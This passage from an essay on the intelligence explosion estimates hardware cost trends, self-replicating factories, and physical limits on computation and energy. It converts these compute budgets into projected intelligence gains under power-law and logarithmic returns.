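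The size of the decline doesn't show that by itself. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, so each doubling was on average about 14 percent harder than the one before. If that continued, another thousandfold increase over twenty years would need a little under four times today's research effort by the end. AI companies are paying the industry hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so it could probably afford that. In the power-law forecast, the growing number of chips to buy is a much bigger problem than the growing cost of designing them.

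Thorstad's physical reasons for pessimism are stronger, because more research funding can't change the size of atoms. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, which makes them hard to manufacture and exposes them to quantum effects. Packing them more tightly also pushes more energy through the same area, which can overheat the circuit.

But Moore's law is about transistors, and the cost of hardware depends on compute per dollar, which designers can also improve by giving more of a chip to the kinds of multiplication that AI uses. Thorstad wrote that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others thought it already had. Compute per dollar has kept improving. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation, and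 found that it grew 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval, 36 to 66 percent). The measure adjusts for the length of the numbers a chip works with, so the gains don't come simply from calculating less precisely.

Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as customers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But growth also averaged 49 percent a year over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016.

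These prices cover only chips. Servers, networks and buildings add substantially to the cost, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. If their prices fall more slowly than chip prices, total spending has to grow faster than the table shows.

### Has compute per dollar grown superexponentially?

Some people think 49 percent a year is a slow period in a faster trend. Kurzweil's chart of compute per dollar since 1900 curves upwards even on a logarithmic axis, which means the doubling time has been shrinking. If so, the superexponential growth in hardware that Thorstad treats as a reason for doubt has been going on for a century.

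A 2023 LessWrong post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, extends the chart with a recent graphics chip and fits a double-exponential curve. On this curve, the doubling time had fallen to 0.93 years by 2023. The post extrapolates roughly a thousandfold improvement by 2030, compared with tenfold if growth is exponential. It argues that other researchers find slower growth because each computing technology follows an S-curve, and those who look at a short period see one technology flattening out but miss its successor.

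So far, the evidence since then goes against the curve. Epoch AI's estimate of 49 percent improvement a year implies a doubling time of 1.7 years, and even the fast end of its range implies 1.4 years. Doubling every year between the P100 and the GB300 would have produced an improvement of about 500-fold instead of 37-fold.

The curve was weak evidence because the post's author fitted it by eye. One commenter, a former chip designer, pointed out that recent hundredfold improvements had taken longer each time: six years from 1997, nine from 2003 and eleven from 2012. Those periods correspond to doubling times of about 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years, whereas a double exponential requires doubling times to shrink. A new technology could still restore the trend, as the post says, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

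Even if Kurzweil's trend were real, the hardware alone might raise intelligence only slowly. On a logarithmic curve, intelligence grows at the rate at which compute's growth rate rises. Suppose the doubling time of compute per dollar fell from three years to one over a century. The growth rate of compute per dollar would triple, rising by about 1.1 percent a year. With a constant budget and no improvement in software, intelligence would eventually grow by 1.1 percent a year too, doubling about every 63 years. Hardware can therefore grow superexponentially and satisfy Thorstad's condition without bringing anything like an intelligence explosion.

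### Factories that build factories

Present world output is a fair limit on the supply of hardware only if the economy grows slowly, and AI might make it grow faster. If robots could build chip factories, power stations, mines and more robots with hardly any human labour, production could expand without waiting for people to save money or train as engineers.

If AI hardware stayed at a fixed share of output, the economy would have to grow 2.2-fold every year to pay for the hardware that the power-law forecast requires. Even if output rose in proportion to intelligence, and so doubled every year, hardware's share would still have to rise by about 12 percent a year.

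The time automated industry takes to copy itself would limit how fast it grows. Suppose a complete set of factories, including its mines and power supply, could copy itself in about two years, the time it now takes to build a gigawatt data centre. Production would then grow by about 39 percent a year. If chips and software kept improving at their recent rates, intelligence with an exponent of 0.3 would double about every fifteen months. For intelligence to double every year, the factories would have to copy themselves in about ten months.

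Thorstad doubts that every stage of hardware production could speed up so much, and a single slow stage would hold up the rest. Thorstad illustrates this with algorithms. If nine tenths of the components could run faster but the remaining tenth couldn't, the whole would be at most ten times as fast. The same arithmetic applies to factories, but it allows a larger speedup than Thorstad suggests. Cutting a two-year construction time to a tenth would leave less than eleven weeks, well under the ten months the power-law forecast requires. The objection is therefore fairly weak against a forecast of an explosion that takes ten years, though it is strong against forecasts of one within days.

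Supplying the hardware would be much harder if returns were logarithmic. If computing power started ten orders of magnitude above the zero point, with the same help from chips and software, production would have to double about every twelve days in the first year, every six days in the second and every three in the third for intelligence to double each year. Factories that copy themselves in a fixed time, however short, produce only exponential growth, so they would eventually fall behind. To keep up, each generation of factories would have to copy itself faster than the last, for as long as intelligence kept doubling and the materials and energy lasted.

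## How much growth physics leaves room for

Hardware can't keep growing exponentially forever, because it would run out of energy. AI chips already draw more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If their power demand quadrupled every year, it would exceed the Sun's entire output in less than 28 years.

Physics therefore rules out endless exponential or superexponential growth in hardware. Endless exponential growth in intelligence would need more hardware than can exist, whether intelligence follows a power law or a logarithm of compute. To estimate how much intelligence would rise before hardware reached its limit, we need the number of orders of magnitude by which compute could still grow and a returns curve to convert that growth into intelligence.

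### Energy per operation

The H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled every two years.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how energy-efficient chips could become with CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all of today's chips. They added up the two largest uses of energy in a calculation, which are switching transistors and charging the wires between them. Switching a transistor takes at least ten times the theoretical minimum energy if the chip is to store bits reliably. They assumed that even a very lean design would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. The energy used to charge the wires is hard to reduce because a given length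 of wire stores about as much charge as it did fifteen years ago.

Their central estimate is that CMOS could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, give or take a factor of five at one standard deviation. If efficiency grows 40 percent a year, that would take about sixteen years.

This limit also affects how cheap computing can get. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips became free, computing would be only 11 times cheaper. With the 200-fold gain in efficiency as well, it would be roughly 2,300 times cheaper, which is about nineteen years of progress at the recent rate of 49 percent a year. After that, compute per dollar could improve only if electricity got cheaper or a different technology replaced CMOS.

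A different technology would still face Landauer's bound. Erasing one bit releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Erasure releases heat because the basic laws of physics never destroy information, so the contents of an erased bit have to go somewhere. If they don't go into another part of the computer's memory, they end up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

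Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this bound to estimate how many operations a chip could do per joule. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result loses at least 8 bits, and Forethought assumes 10 to account for intermediate steps. A chip at Landauer's bound could then do about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Forethought estimates that today's chips do about 10^13. That leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, which Forethought rounds down to 6.

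### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound applies only to erasure, and a computer doesn't have to erase anything. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can run a calculation forwards, copy the answer, and run the calculation backwards to return its memory to the starting state. In principle, such reversible computing can use arbitrarily little energy.

Reversible computing takes extra memory and time. In *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) describe a machine that saves its state at regular points so that it can reverse its calculation. When its memory is full, adding room for one more saved state doubles the length of calculation it can finish without erasing, but nearly triples the number of steps. Ten more saved states would allow a calculation about a thousand times as long, but it would take up to 59,000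 times as many steps. Each step also wastes some energy unless the machine runs extremely slowly. They find that when memory and time are limited, a long calculation uses the least energy if the machine works reversibly for a stretch, erases one saved state, and repeats. If erasing a state uses less energy than a reversible step, the machine should erase every time.

Existing hardware is far from these limits. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for reversible circuits, notes that switching in ordinary CMOS uses about a million times the energy of Landauer's bound. When a reversible CMOS circuit erases a bit, it loses the full switching energy rather than the theoretical minimum. *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) proposes storing bits in electron spins instead. Loss estimates from an existing device that an operation would use about 100 times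 Landauer's bound at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and that better devices could go below the bound. However, a refrigerator in a warm room needs at least 74 joules to remove each joule of heat at that temperature.

Nobody can yet say how many orders of magnitude reversible computing would add in practice, so the budget below stops at Landauer's bound.

### From data centres to the Sun

The other way to get more compute is to use more power. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity in early 2025, and supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the power available to AI by 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Collecting the Sun's output in space could add another nine orders of magnitude.

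About 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach Earth, and the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Starting from 10 gigawatts, AI's power supply could grow by about seven orders of magnitude if it used all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and by between sixteen and seventeen if it used everything the Sun emits. Forethought gets slightly lower figures, partly because it leaves most of the energy for other uses.

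Better chips could increase computing power by six orders of magnitude and more power by another fourteen, for a total of twenty. Forethought calls its estimates a rough research note and deliberately ignores regulation and other human constraints, so twenty is closer to a ceiling on this kind of hardware than a forecast.

Software could raise effective compute further. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6, which didn't yet exist, would take about 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore save five orders of magnitude. Better data and algorithms than the brain's might save another four to ten, for a middle estimate of about twelve in total. This estimate is much less certain than the hardware figures, because no physical law sets the minimum computation that learning requires.

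### The outermost limits

The energy in a computer limits how fast it can calculate. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, which limits it to 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this rule to one kilogram of matter with all its mass converted into usable energy and got about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

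Lloyd's computer would be a plasma at about a billion degrees. Even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors alone would require about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the maximum speed by a further three orders of magnitude for parallel calculations and nine for serial ones.

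Lloyd estimates that ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10^40 operations per second per kilogram, still more than twenty orders of magnitude beyond an H100. But if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, a kilogram of this matter would give off about 3 × 10^19 watts of heat, well over a hundred times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Energy and heat would stop the growth of conventional computers long before the quantum speed limit did.

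### Why expansion into space is at most cubic

A civilization that had used up the Sun's energy could turn to other stars. Our galaxy has about 200 billion, so using all of them would add just over eleven orders of magnitude to its energy supply. If compute quadrupled every year, it would need all of them within nineteen years. In that time, even a spacecraft travelling at the speed of light could reach only about a hundred.

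Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years an expanding civilization occupies at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. If stars are spread evenly, the available energy is proportional to the sphere's volume, and so to t³. Doubling the elapsed time multiplies it by eight. The annual growth rate is about 3/t, so it falls from roughly 3 percent after a century to 0.3 percent after a millennium. Exponential growth at any constant rate eventually overtakes cubic growth. Even cubic growth is optimistic, because the galaxy is a thin disc. Once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars within reach grows only with the square of time.

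Ord also calls growth beyond the solar system "slow and cubic", and concludes that if a galaxy-sized superintelligence would be smarter than one powered by a single star, getting there would take a long time. If intelligence scales as compute to the power of 0.3, cubic growth in compute makes intelligence grow as t^0.9, slightly slower than linearly. If intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute, it grows only as the logarithm of time. Expansion into space can't sustain exponential growth in intelligence in either case.

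### What the budget buys

Forethought measures its budget only in effective compute. The table converts that budget into intelligence using three returns curves. As before, the logarithmic curve starts ten orders of magnitude above its zero point.

| Limits reached | Orders of magnitude | Power law, exponent 0.3 | Power law, exponent 0.05 | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS chips, energy from Earth | 7 | 130-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.7-fold |
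| Chips at Landauer's bound, energy from Earth | 11 | 2,000-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Software only | 12 | 4,000-fold | 4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Chips at Landauer's bound, all solar energy | 20 | 1 million-fold | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| The same, plus software | 32 | 4 billion-fold | 40-fold | 4.2-fold |

Twenty orders of magnitude allow almost twenty doublings of intelligence with an exponent of 0.3, but fewer than two with logarithmic returns.

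The thousandfold rise in intelligence that advocates have in mind fits within twenty orders of magnitude of growth in computing power only if intelligence grows as computing power raised to an exponent of at least 0.15. The time-horizon estimates of the exponent are well above that. The exponent is almost exactly 0.15 if intelligence is measured as one divided by a language model's loss above the floor, and far too low if it is measured as one divided by total loss.

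Errors in the computing budget matter much more if intelligence follows a power law than if it grows logarithmically. Five extra orders of magnitude of computing power would multiply the final level of intelligence by 32 under a power law with an exponent of 0.3, but would raise the logarithmic result only from threefold to 3.5-fold. The logarithmic result depends more on where the curve starts. If computing power is now two orders of magnitude above the point where the curve gives zero intelligence, twenty more would raise intelligence elevenfold.

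On the logarithmic curve in the table, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take 9,990 orders of magnitude more compute, which no conceivable source could supply. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimates that the whole universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since it began. That is only about ninety orders of magnitude more than today's AI chips could perform in a year, enough to raise intelligence tenfold on this curve.

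### How soon the budget would run out

If compute grew fourfold a year, as it has in the largest training runs over the past decade, it would use up twenty orders of magnitude in about 33 years. With an exponent of 0.3, intelligence would double every twenty months during that time. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, like recent sales of AI chips, using them up would take fifty years.

If intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute, doubling it every two years would use up the same compute budget in just over three years. Compute would have to grow about 14,000-fold in the first year, 700,000-fold in the second and 190 million-fold in the third. If intelligence instead grows as compute to the power of 0.3, it could double every two years for forty years before reaching the same physical limit, and would end up far higher.

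These dates treat the budget as a single pool, but some parts of it would run out before others. If compute grew fourfold a year and chips became 40 percent more efficient each year, power use would have to grow almost threefold a year, using up the five orders of magnitude available on Earth in about eleven years. By then, intelligence would have risen nearly a hundredfold if it scales with an exponent of 0.3, or about 1.7-fold if it follows the logarithmic curve. Continuing at that pace would require building solar collectors in space or improving chips much faster than in the past.

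Power demand has grown more slowly so far. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that, as of 2025, the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year. At that rate, it would use up five orders of magnitude in about seventeen years. Finance, factories and electricity grids would probably slow growth much earlier.

### How much could change before the limit

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. But finite limits can still allow enormous changes. Computers are so far from their physical limits that Hutter thinks turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would reasonably approximate a singularity.

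This could be true even if returns are logarithmic. At the LessWrong estimate of 50 IQ points for every tenfold increase in compute, twenty orders of magnitude would add 1,000 points. The estimate may not hold anywhere near that far. Still, a logarithmic curve doesn't imply that a threefold rise on it would be unimportant.

Extra compute could also change the world without making any individual AI system smarter. Genewein and colleagues point out that a ten-billion-fold increase in effective compute would be enough to run more copies of each of today's AI systems than there are people on Earth. They argue that if the systems were as intelligent as people and ran much faster, billions of them together would amount to superintelligence. The doubts about whether extra copies can replace better researchers apply here too.

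Hutter is more cautious about counting greater speed or a larger population as greater intelligence. If extra compute sped up a simulated society and its surroundings equally, its members wouldn't notice a difference. If it only added more members, each would be no smarter than before, although the society as a whole might be. Hutter also accepts that engineering problems could stop growth well before physics does. The result might then be closer to the Industrial Revolution, after which the economy doubled every fifteen years instead of every nine hundred, or less dramatic still.
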